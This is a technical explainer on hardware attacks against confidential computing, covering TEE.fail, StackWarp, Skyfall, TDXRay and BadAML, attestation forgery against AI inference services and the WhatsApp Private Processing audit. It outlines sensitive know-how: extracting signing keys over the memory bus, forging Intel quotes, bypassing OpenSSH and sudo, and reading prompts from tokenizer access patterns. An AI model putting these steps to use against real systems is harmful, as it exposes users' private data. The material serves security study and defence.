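To speed up the multiplication, the program prepares a table of small multiples of G. It goes through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry. With two bits at a time, the table has four entries. If the program copies each entry it needs to one fixed address, only four ciphertexts can appear there.

| Next two bits of k | Table entry | Ciphertext at the fixed address |
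|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 7C |
| 01 | G | E1 |
| 10 | 2G | 3A |
| 11 | 3G | 95 |

The attacker sees 3A, 95 and E1 on the bus and uses this dictionary to translate them into the bits 10, 11 and 01, so k is 101101 in binary, or 45. Suppose n is 61 and the public values are h = 20, r = 9 and s = 54. Then sk − h is 2,410, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 61. The inverse of 9 is 34, because 9 × 34 = 306 leaves a remainder of 1. The private key is the remainder of 34 × 31, which is 17.

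A real key has 256 bits, so the attacker has to match many more entries, but the method is the same and one signature is enough. *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues' summary of the attack for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes building such a dictionary from the encrypted table and matching the fetched entries against it.

Constant-time code does not prevent this. Cryptographic libraries use such code so that the running time and the addresses accessed do not depend on the key, which defeats attackers who measure timing or watch addresses. But the fetched value still crosses the bus, and deterministic encryption makes it recognisable.

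### WireTap and the $1,000 interposer

Several of the same researchers had published the first version of the attack, WireTap, on 30 September 2025. It worked against scalable SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost at about $1,000, including the logic analyser that records the signals. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, and received the secret seed its members share.

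TEE.fail extends the method to DDR5 and to TDX. Earlier work put the cost of observing a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. Accounts of the time needed range from three to about 15 minutes.

Their equipment could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules to turn on TDX. The researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module and changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted was stored on the module they were watching. They also forced the data out of the processor's caches, because a program working from the cache sends nothing over the bus, and controlled the program's execution so that the analyser recorded at the right moment. Like the active interposer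 attacks, the attack requires control of the host's software.

### The key that certifies Intel's signing keys

Intel's quotes depend on a chain of keys:

1. Intel issues a certificate for a Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK, which belongs to one particular server.
2. Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small program that runs under SGX, holds the PCK and uses it to certify an attestation key.
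3. A second Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, signs quotes with the attestation key.

Both SGX and TDX rely on this chain. The two programs keep their data in the server's ordinary memory, where an interposer can observe it. Chuang and colleagues recovered the PCK from a single signing operation. They then generated their own attestation key and certified it with the stolen PCK, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer without the Quoting Enclave.

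The TEE.fail researchers attacked a server that had all of Intel's security updates and that Intel's verification software rated "UpToDate", the highest level. Unlike BadFuse on AMD's Milan processors, which starts from old, faulty firmware, TEE.fail requires no firmware flaw. Requiring a newer version therefore doesn't help a verifier, because no version fixes the problem. The researchers also signed a TDX quote containing nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as UpToDate.

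Intel can revoke a stolen PCK but, like AMD with a stolen VCEK, first has to learn of the theft.

The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX to hide pending transactions from its server operators. In a test installation, they showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of other users, without being noticed.

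Moving the PCK to safer hardware would not be enough for Intel to prevent such attacks. On Secret Network, Chuang and colleagues observed the network's own program instead of targeting Intel's keys. They recovered a private key from the program's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share.

### On AMD, an application's key

The AMD part of TEE.fail resembles this last attack. The researchers recovered an ECDSA signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 EPYC processor with ciphertext hiding.

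Ciphertext hiding did not help because it only blocks reads by the hypervisor, and an interposer captures the ciphertext on its way to the memory module. TDX has an equivalent rule with the same limit. When the host tries to read a VM's private memory, the hardware returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext (Intel, 2026).

The key stolen on AMD belonged to an application. It was not the VCEK, which signs AMD's attestation reports, and Chuang and colleagues do not describe forging an AMD report. The attack breaks attestation itself on Intel, while on AMD it reveals what a genuinely attested VM is doing.

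In either case, an attacker could read the user's private prompt. Suppose a service identifies its end of an encrypted connection with a key of this kind and includes the hash of the public key in its AMD report. Even if the report is genuine, the VM runs the published software, and the hash is correct, an attacker who has copied the private key from the memory bus can pose as the VM in new connections and receive the prompts.

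### Two valid reports and no protection

Chuang and colleagues tested how a stolen PCK affects services that must present separate reports for their VM and GPU. They chose two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network that lets developers run their programs under TDX with few changes. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to run code interactively, and the other is a front end for a language model.

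In outline, the deception works like this:

1. The attacker runs the application on an ordinary server, where they can read everything in its memory.
2. The attacker signs a TDX quote with the measurement that the user expects. The quote also contains the user's random value and the hash of a public key that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker obtains a fresh report from an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, which can be in any other computer.
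4. The user receives both reports, finds them valid and sends the prompt.

Only the TDX quote is forged. The Nvidia report is authentic and accurately describes a GPU with sound firmware and its protection switched on, but that GPU doesn't process the user's prompt. The researchers write that they could use an Nvidia report from a different computer "as if it were our own".

The attack works because Nvidia's report describes the GPU without identifying the processor or VM it is attached to. Normally, an agent in the measured VM connects the two by checking the GPU's report. Intel's attestation service uses the same design. It collects separate evidence from the VM and the GPU, and relies on the processor's side to establish trust in the GPU. If the quote is forged, its measurement describes an agent that never ran.

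*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a service that puts Nvidia's report in the user data field of the TDX quote, so that the processor signs both together. This prevents an attacker from pairing a valid quote from one server with a GPU report from another, unless the attacker has a stolen PCK and can forge the whole quote, including the user data field.

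### The link between processor and GPU in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the companies involved had made some progress on connecting the two reports. In July, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia published a draft standard for the result a verifier issues after checking a TDX VM together with its GPUs. In the draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) want users to release secrets only if all the parts "are bound and trusted". One field records whether the parts are provably bound to each other, and its value can be true, false or unknown.

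However, the field is optional, and its definition does not specify what proof the verifier needs. The draft's sample result sets the field to true for a GPU in Nvidia's "bounce buffer" mode, which Nvidia's release notes describe for its Hopper GPUs. In this mode, encrypted data waits in a shared area of memory on its way between the VM and the GPU. Here too, the processor's side has to establish that the GPU is the right one. The draft also assumes that nobody adds or swaps a GPU after the service starts.

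The next generation of hardware connects the VM more directly to the GPU, using an industry protocol called TDISP. With TDISP, a device proves its identity and configuration to a confidential VM before the VM shares its private memory with it. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO, now renamed Trusted I/O. Both also encrypt the link between the processor and the device.

Intel has built TDX Connect into its Xeon 6 processors, and Nvidia announced plans to support this kind of connection on its Blackwell GPUs. AMD lists Trusted I/O for the EPYC 9005 series. Software support has come more slowly. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2025), a set of proposed changes to the Linux kernel, divided the work into four phases, starting with link encryption and ending with device attestation. The changes covered only the first phase. In a talk the following October, *SEV-TIO implementation challenges*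 (2026), Kardashevskiy said that the work was still under way and that the current stages were meant to support basic functionality.

This design probably will not stop the attack on dstack, even when it is complete. The VM and the processor's trusted firmware check the GPU, and the user learns the result from evidence the processor signs. An attacker who can forge that signature can claim that the check took place.

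To stop an attacker from borrowing another machine's report, the GPU would have to sign a statement identifying the processor it is connected to. The attacker would then need a GPU attached to the server whose PCK they had stolen. That would make the attack more expensive, but an attacker who owns the server could install a suitable GPU, negotiate the encryption keys with their own software and decrypt whatever the GPU returned. A better GPU report therefore cannot fully make up for a forged processor report.

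Larger systems make the problem harder. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia scheduled a talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches in its Vera Rubin racks as a single trusted system.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025, and neither treated it as a flaw in its product. Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. For WireTap, Intel had declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had already said that this kind of memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. AMD likewise referred to its published threat model.

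One practical argument for this exclusion is that a stranger can't walk into a large data centre with an interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists the armed guards, biometric access controls and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and notes that a chain of people would know if an interposer were installed on a live server. The same post quotes Dionna Glaze, who led much of Google's work on verifiable VM firmware before leaving in 2025. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to expect confidential computing to remove the need to trust the host, and describes its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

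Many services nevertheless use confidential computing to remove the need to trust the host. Chuang and colleagues found "a clear gap" between the manufacturers' threat model and these uses. In some blockchain networks, anyone can contribute a server from any location by presenting a valid report. The protection is meant to guard against the server's owner, who may keep the server at home. Operators of such networks had often dismissed physical attacks as requiring a well-equipped laboratory, a position that is hard to defend now that the equipment costs less than $1,000. The security writer Bruce Schneier sides with the researchers, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

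The manufacturers are right that they never promised this protection, and they said so years before the attacks. A service that advertises that attestation removes the need to trust its operator therefore promises more than the makers of its hardware do. This applies to AI services as much as to blockchains. A company that rents GPUs from a small hosting firm, or from strangers through an online marketplace, trusts people it knows little about not to open the server.

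Calling the attack out of scope understates who is at risk. As with the voltage glitch on AMD's chips, an attacker can extract the key from their own server and use it against customers of a guarded data centre. The data centre's physical security protects those customers only if the verifier also confirms that the server is located there.

### Encryption that never repeats itself

The most thorough remedy is to change the memory encryption. SGX on older desktop processors included a value in the encryption that changed with every write. If n counts the writes to address A, the ciphertext becomes

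C = E( K, A, n, data )

and the same answer from the VM looks different each time, so a dictionary is useless. According to Chuang and colleagues, giving this up on servers raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Restoring it would add less overhead than full protection against old data. The processor would have to store a counter for each block, but against an attacker who only reads memory, it would not need the tree of further counters that detects a rollback. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a server with 4 TB of data would need another 512 GB, though shorter counters would reduce this. An attacker with an active interposer could still put back an old counter and make the ciphertexts repeat, so a design without the tree would stop TEE.fail but might not stop later attacks.

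No update can add this to existing servers. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption engine in its current processors through microcode. The cryptographic integrity mode that Intel recommends against Battering RAM doesn't help either, because it detects altered data but leaves the encryption deterministic.

AMD's overview of its processor generations lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for the EPYC 9006 series but doesn't explain them. AMD may therefore be preparing some protection in new hardware, though it plans none for chips already in use.

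### Lists of known chips

Until such hardware arrives, Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept only individual processors known to be in physically secure places. As with keys stolen from Milan chips, this works against outsiders because a PCK's certificate identifies the server the key came from. The attack on the language model's front end then fails at the TDX quote, wherever the GPU report came from.

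Someone has to compile the list, keep it up to date and convince users that it is accurate. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running the servers sign a certificate for each chip's identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the report's identifier matches one in a valid certificate from the organisation. If a server is sold or compromised, the organisation revokes the server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

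Sakurai's prototype handles SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent technology. On TDX, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds. This added 36% to the time for verifying the quote, but someone waiting for a language model to answer would not notice it. The protection depends entirely on attackers being unable to get at the organisation's servers, and Sakurai leaves aside the case in which they can.

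### Proof that a server is in a data centre

A list is more useful if a known company vouches for it. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic proof that a confidential VM runs on hardware in an identifiable provider's facility. Several projects are trying to supply such proof.

| Project | Who confirms the server's location or owner | What the verifier checks | Main limitation |
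|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The server's owner | The owner's signature on the identifier in Intel's certificate | SGX and TDX only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud company | A link between the VM's report and a separate security chip, or a virtual version of it, that the company has certified | Slower, and relies on a second type of security hardware |
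| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | An entry in their shared register of chips and locations | People have to inspect the servers |

POE works much like Sakurai's certificates but uses an identifier that the owner can replace. This helps with servers that are second-hand or pass through many hands before installation. If someone stole the PCK along the way, the owner can reset the server to its factory state, which gives it a new identifier. Quotes forged with the stolen key still carry the old identifier, which the owner has never endorsed. Sakurai's prototype uses a different Intel identifier and leaves resettable ones to future work.

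DCEA, developed by researchers at the blockchain company Flashbots and several universities, also checks the hypervisor. It limits how long the server may take to answer, which helps expose requests forwarded to a distant machine. But it is slower. Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a signed statement from the virtual security chip and 550 milliseconds for one from a physical chip.

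The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found in 2026 that Microsoft Azure signs a statement that a confidential VM runs in its cloud, but Google Cloud did not do this for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Because Google publishes its VM firmware, someone could run that firmware on a server in a basement and obtain a quote that looks as if it came from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix. The Proof of Cloud Alliance was running only its first stage, in which people visit a server and confirm who controls it, and its public register could not yet be searched.

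According to the same post, every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so afterwards, without waiting for these tools to mature. Secret Network, for example, admits servers on Azure automatically and requires approval for others.

All these remedies bring back some of the trust that attestation was meant to replace. A cloud company that endorses its own servers can still open them, so the user relies on the operator's guarantee about itself. This is still considerably better than relying on an unknown server in an unknown location, because a named company is answerable for what happens. The endorsement also reflects the company's records at one point in time. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data-centre operator who removes an endorsed server from the building. Anyone checking the server's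 reports would still conclude that it is in the data centre until the endorsement expires or the company updates its inventory.

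## StackWarp and Skyfall: attacks on a VM that was honestly reported

Suppose the server is where its owner says it is, nobody has stolen a key, and every field of the attestation report is correct. Once the user sends the private prompt, its safety depends on the processor keeping the hypervisor out of the VM. The report's measurement covers only what the VM contained at launch, so a hypervisor that gets in later can read or alter the VM without making the report false. Fabricked does this by turning on debug mode after the attestation check, but that changes a setting that appears in the report. StackWarp and Skyfall, published in January and November 2026, change nothing that appears in the report.

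Nobody could know which hash to expect from a running VM, because its memory and registers change constantly and depend on what its users send. The verifier therefore has to infer the VM's current state from the image that started and the protection the processor is supposed to provide. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a design for running customised language models, notes that attestation proves which program and TCB are in use but does not limit what leaks through shared hardware or network traffic.

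### StackWarp: moving the VM's stack pointer

With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), one processor core runs two threads at once. The two threads have separate registers but share the core's caches and much of its circuitry. The hypervisor can run a confidential VM on one thread and its own code on the other.

A program keeps its local variables and the addresses its functions return to in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Programs move this pointer so often that AMD's cores have a stack engine, a circuit that adds up small changes to the pointer and updates the register later.

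In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues describe an undocumented setting that turns off the stack engine for the whole core. The core's two threads do not switch at the same time. If the hypervisor changes the setting while the other thread is using the stack, the core writes the data to memory but delays moving the stack pointer until the hypervisor changes the setting back. The hypervisor can use its own code to build up a delayed movement of a chosen size, then apply it to the VM's stack pointer. The researchers moved the pointer by up to 640 bytes in either direction, and an attacker can repeat the shift to move it further.

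With the pointer in the wrong place, a program reads the wrong variables or returns to the wrong point in its code. The attacker doesn't need to read the VM's memory or know its encryption key.

The researchers confirmed the fault on eight processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Their table lists only two of these as supporting SEV, the EPYC 7252 (Rome) and the EPYC 9124 (Genoa). Their Zen 5 chip was a desktop Ryzen, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the attack breaks confidential VMs on fully patched Zen 5. However, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the Zen 5 EPYC 9005 series as affected, along with the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. It lists Naples and Rome as unaffected, presumably because they do not offer SEV-SNP. A similar search on an Intel Xeon with TDX produced crashes but no comparable effect.

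### An RSA key, a login and administrator rights

In one demonstration, the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit private RSA key from a single faulty signature and a correct signature of the same message. An RSA key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, many libraries calculate one half of a signature modulo p and the other modulo q, then combine them. If a fault spoils only the half modulo p, the faulty signature S′ and the correct signature S still agree modulo q. Their difference is a multiple of q but not of p, so their greatest common divisor with N gives the secret prime:

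q = gcd( S − S′, N )

Suppose p = 5, q = 11 and N = 55, with a public exponent of 3. The correct signature of the message 2 is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. A fault in the half of the computation done modulo 5 might produce 51 instead. The two signatures differ by 33, and the greatest common divisor of 33 and 55 is 11, which is q. Dividing 55 by 11 gives p, which is 5.

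Zhang and colleagues shifted the pointer while Intel's IPP cryptographic library was doing the calculation. They also attacked three programs that control access to a Linux system.

| Target | Effect of the shift | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signing in Intel's library | Half of the signature is wrong, which reveals the private key | 49 of 100 |
| OpenSSH, a remote login service | The service skips the password comparison | 7 of 10 |
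| sudo, which grants administrator rights | The program takes an ordinary user for the administrator | 16 of 20 |
| The Linux kernel | The kernel continues at an address the attacker chose | 10 of 10 |

In the OpenSSH attack, the hypervisor moves the pointer just before the program finishes looking up the stored password. The lookup function then returns to the wrong place, where the program treats any nonzero result as a successful login. Each login attempt took less than eight seconds, and failed attempts did not crash the VM. At a success rate of 70%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

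The kernel attack is weaker evidence than you would expect from its perfect score. The researchers ran it on a Ryzen chip that their table lists as lacking SEV, and they only made the kernel halt. The attack also requires a program already running inside the VM. An attacker who has logged in and used sudo to become an administrator does not need it, because an administrator can already read the prompts in the VM's memory. A service could remove those two targets by leaving OpenSSH and sudo out of its image, but the fault would remain.

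### The microcode numbers that exclude StackWarp

The researchers told AMD about the flaw on 24 March 2025. On 14 July, AMD released new microcode that operators can load without restarting the server, and it published its bulletin on 15 January 2026. AMD rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, counting a limited loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of a private key.

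AMD added the TCB values for verifiers on 27 February, six weeks after publishing the flaw. The values, converted here to decimal, refer to the microcode part of the TCB version.

| EPYC processor | Minimum microcode number |
|---|---|
| Milan | 222 |
| Milan-X | 71 |
| Genoa | 86 |
| Genoa-X | 81 |
| Bergamo | 27 |
| Turin | 81 |
| Turin Dense | 78 |

The numbers can't be compared between variants, even within one series. Genoa, Genoa-X and Bergamo all belong to the 9004 series, but a verifier that required 27 for the whole series could accept an unpatched Genoa. AMD gives no value for the 8004 series. On Milan, the number can't be trusted if someone has extracted the chip's root seed with BadFuse.

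The attack also fails if the hypervisor cannot use the core's second thread. AMD has announced SMT protection, which keeps that thread idle while a confidential VM runs. Zhang and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether this feature is on, but they could not test it because KVM, Linux's standard hypervisor, did not yet support it. A simpler option is to switch off multithreading on the whole server, which reduces performance somewhat. AMD's firmware specification lets the VM's owner require this in the policy.

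Software inside the VM can block some of the attacks. With AMD's Shadow Stack, the processor keeps a second copy of each return address and stops the program if the two differ. This would block the attack on the kernel, but not the one on sudo, which changes data but not return addresses.

### Skyfall: what a VM leaves in the cache

Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads a VM's data from the processor's cache, where it is unencrypted. It exploits a shortcut in how AMD processors search the cache. Each piece of data can be in one of several places, and the processor predicts which one from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it checks the full address. The Transient Scheduler Attacks, disclosed in July 2025, had shown that the timing of instructions can reveal such data.

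Those attacks used hashes of virtual addresses, which are the addresses ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' summary, explains that the processor also hashes physical addresses and addresses it uses internally. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of an address holding protected data.

The hypervisor gets the data into the cache by making the VM fail to start. According to The Hacker News, the processor caches part of the VM's saved state before the start fails, then skips the usual cleanup. The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. They also read decrypted microcode updates, which could help an attacker work out what AMD has fixed.

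To capture the disk key, the researchers changed the VM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not do this unnoticed if the measurement covered the kernel. The researchers say that an attacker could instead use a technique called SEV-Step to interrupt the VM after each instruction until the key reaches the registers. This is plausible because the StackWarp researchers also stepped through VMs one instruction at a time and hit the chosen point in 92 of 100 trials. But while the experiment shows that the key can leak from the registers, it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could find it in an unmodified VM.

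AMD lists microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November, with fixes for embedded processors later. The minimum versions for StackWarp date from July 2025, so a server can meet them and still be vulnerable to Skyfall. Verifiers need to require a newer microcode version.

### Model weights and inputs in the pattern of writes

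Besides the secrets found on any server, such as disk keys and passwords, a confidential VM that runs an AI model holds the users' inputs and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker may be able to recover the inputs and weights from encrypted memory because SEV-SNP's encryption is deterministic.

For example, many neural networks replace every negative intermediate result with zero. If a network always writes one of these results to the same address, the same ciphertext appears there whenever the result is zero. A hypervisor that can read the ciphertext learns which inputs led to a zero. One observation reveals little, but a network produces thousands of intermediate results for each input.

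Yuan, Liu and colleagues used this kind of leak in *HyperTheft* to steal model weights from AMD's SEV. The stolen weights are meant to reproduce the model's behaviour and need not match the originals. Their later *CIPHERSTEAL* recovers the data users submit. Both attacks assume a malicious host that can observe the ciphertext as the model writes to memory.

A hypervisor can also test guesses about a VM's data. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) had the server re-encrypt a VM's data at addresses they chose, and used the resulting ciphertext to recover passwords, cryptographic keys and kernel memory.

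Ciphertext hiding should stop all three attacks when they come from the hypervisor, because it prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. An interposer on the memory bus can still read it. Ciphertext hiding does not affect StackWarp, which changes a register, or Skyfall, which reads data that the processor has already decrypted.

Weights can leak even if the attacker sees no ciphertext. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering the weights and biases (constants added to intermediate results) of a small network in an Intel SGX enclave from the memory locations the program accessed. Earlier attacks that copied a model by querying it needed around 100 runs per parameter, even for simple networks, which would mean 800 billion runs for a language model with 8 billion parameters. The new attack is more efficient, but success on a small network does not show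 that it would work on a model of that size.

### TDXRay: reading a prompt from the tokenizer

Users' prompts are easier to steal than the weights of a large model. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and looks each one up in a table. The table entries it reads therefore depend on what the user wrote. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that a host can use to trace a TDX VM's memory accesses to within 64 bytes.

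Suppose the attacker has learned, by sending their own prompts, that the tokenizer reads location 210 for "I", 87 for "have" and 934 for "asthma". If the tokenizer then reads 210, 87 and 934 while processing another user's prompt, the attacker knows that the prompt contains "I have asthma". *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that TDXRay recovered prompts from an unmodified VM with more than 90% similarity to the originals, across several families of models.

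The attacker mainly needs to control the host and to have located the table by sending test prompts. The table stays in place until the tokenizer restarts, so one search works for many victims. A cloud company that hosts a public chat service could easily meet both requirements. Running the model on a confidential GPU would not help if the tokenizer still ran on the main processor, as it usually does.

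This kind of attack works on TDX even though TDX already prevents the host from reading ciphertext, so ciphertext hiding would not stop it on AMD either. AMD does not dispute that its processors reveal such memory access patterns, but calls the techniques known, documented and outside the SEV-SNP threat model (*TDXRay*, 2026). Intel points out that software inside the VM can prevent the leak (*TDXRay*, 2026). Both companies advise developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

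This is established practice in cryptographic libraries, but a tokenizer's main task is to look up secret text in a table. It could hide the text by reading the whole table for every token, which would take 100,000 reads per token for a table with 100,000 entries. *OTRO* instead uses square-root ORAM, which shuffles the table and adds dummy reads so that the pattern of reads doesn't depend on the text. The number of reads grows roughly with the square root of the table's size. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, though the method also has to reshuffle the table from time to time.

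Hornetz and colleagues suggest that the VM could watch for an attack, because the tracing causes unusually many page faults and cache misses. Detecting an attack would not undo a leak, but the VM could then stop accepting prompts. In hardware, the cache could distinguish data by encryption key as well as by address, which would remove the timing signal that two of the tracing methods rely on.

### What a verifier can require

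The defenses against these attacks appear in different parts of an SEV-SNP report. StackWarp and Skyfall are fixed in microcode, so a verifier can check the microcode number in the TCB version. The verifier can also require the ciphertext hiding setting, but this excludes Milan and Genoa, which lack the feature.

Another setting limits the host's access to the processor's power readings. AMD (2026) says this limit mitigates PowerHooK, an attack that repeats parts of a VM's calculations and uses the power readings to recover encryption keys. The VM's owner can require the limit in the policy, according to AMD's firmware specification. AMD also recommends that developers use algorithms that resist power analysis.

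The platform has no setting to check for attacks like TDXRay, because the leak comes from how the software in the VM uses memory. A verifier can require the measurement to match an image that contains a hardened tokenizer and a monitor that detects tracing. Someone also has to examine the tokenizer's code and test whether its memory accesses reveal the text.

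## The WhatsApp Private Processing audit: what the report left unchecked

Attestation can fail even when the processor works as AMD intended. The service may leave some of its software out of the measurement, or the user's device may skip a check. This happened in early versions of Private Processing, the system Meta built to run language models on WhatsApp messages. Two security companies reviewed it in the first half of 2025, before its launch, and their published reports date from August.

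### From the phone to the model

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Features such as summaries of unread messages need models too large for a phone, so the phone has to send text to a server. Meta wants to provide these features without being able to read the text.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, describes servers with SEV-SNP processors from AMD and H100 GPUs from Nvidia. A confidential VM called the Orchestrator receives requests from phones, and other confidential VMs run the models. A request takes this path:

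1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's internet address, and Meta's gateway chooses a server without knowing who the user is.
3. The Orchestrator generates a new key pair and requests an attestation report. The 64 bytes it supplies cover the public key and a random value from the phone.
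4. The phone checks the report and, if everything matches, sends the text through a connection that ends inside the Orchestrator.
5. The Orchestrator checks the report of a VM that runs a model, then forwards the text to it. That VM checked its GPU's report when it started.
6. The answer returns to the phone encrypted.

The credential and the relay are meant to stop Meta from directing a particular user to a compromised server. For some features, the phone sends its text directly over Meta's network once the gateway has chosen a server, which can reveal the phone's address. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection from a minimum number of servers and strict limits on retries.

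The phone accepts any measurement with a recent signature from Cloudflare, instead of storing a single expected one. Cloudflare keeps a public log of the approved images for Meta, and researchers can obtain the images and look for malicious code. A Meta employee could still log a malicious image and run it, but this would leave evidence. The protection therefore depends partly on deterrence, and the image may leak someone's messages before anyone discovers it.

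Some text can leave the VMs even when the report is valid. To get current information, the model can write a search query and send it unencrypted to Meta's other servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of 100 characters. It does not link queries to the user's identity, and users can view them or turn web search off.

### Eight serious findings, all about attestation

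Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants spent February 2025 examining the design, the source code and running servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings. It rates eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational, meaning that those 12 posed no immediate risk.

The consultants treated Meta's own employees as possible attackers but did not attempt physical attacks on the servers. All eight high-severity findings concern attestation. In each case, AMD's signature could have been valid, but a phone or a VM failed to check something, or the measurement did not show what outsiders needed to know.

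### Files loaded after the measurement

A confidential VM needs some settings that differ from server to server, such as host names and certificates. The host supplied these on a virtual disk, which the VM read after the secure processor had finished the measurement. One file on the disk set environment variables, named values that Linux passes to a program when it starts.

One such variable makes Linux load an extra library into the program. An employee with access to the host could have set this variable and put a malicious library on the same disk, disguised as one of the log signatures the VM expected there. The library would have run with administrator rights and could have copied users' messages into the server's logs. The attestation report would have shown the correct measurement because the measured image had not changed.

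Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, whose values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. An attacker therefore can't enter a file's full path, which needs a slash. The general rule in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) is that developers should either measure everything a VM loads or treat it as hostile.

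### BadAML: hardware tables that contain code

An operating system usually learns what hardware it is running on from tables in a standard format called ACPI. In a VM, the hypervisor supplies the tables because it decides which devices the VM has. The tables can also contain small programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the kernel runs to set up a device. These programs can read and write memory.

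The measurement of WhatsApp's VMs did not cover the tables. Hess and colleagues added a table for an invented device. The table contained a program that wrote a marker value to a chosen memory address. After the VM started, they found the value at that address. An attacker could use such a program to read messages or change the kernel.

*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) develops the same weakness into a complete attack. A malicious cloud company supplies an AML program that writes the company's own code into the memory of the VM's kernel, which then runs that code with full privileges. The researchers demonstrated this on both Linux and Windows. The attack extends work they presented at Black Hat Europe in 2024, according to their research group at the University of Tokyo (Shinagawa Laboratory, 2025). Corgea's security advisory, *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code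 execution*, describes the same risk in Contrast, a product for running software in confidential VMs.

Neither memory encryption nor the reverse map table prevents the attack. The VM's kernel runs the AML program, so the processor decrypts whatever the program reads and treats every write as the VM's own. The attack needs no hardware flaw and works on processors from different manufacturers.

Takekoshi and colleagues considered three existing remedies, each with a drawback:

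- The VM could do without ACPI, but it would lose compatibility with ordinary software.
- The VM could refuse configuration data from the host, but the cloud company could then no longer adjust the VM's hardware easily.
- The measurement could cover the tables, but someone would have to judge whether tables from an untrusted company are harmless.

Meta chose to measure the tables. Its VMs now start with a small program, adapted from Google's Project Oak, that checks the host's table against an expected hash. That hash is part of the measurement, so an attacker who replaced both the table and the hash would change the measurement. The public log shows the hash but not what the table does, so Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish the table too.

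Takekoshi and colleagues propose a sandbox that makes auditing the tables unnecessary. A confidential VM encrypts all its memory except what it shares with the host or with devices, and the sandbox lets AML programs access only that unencrypted memory. The researchers tested it on 18 combinations of cloud company, operating system and processor, using servers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

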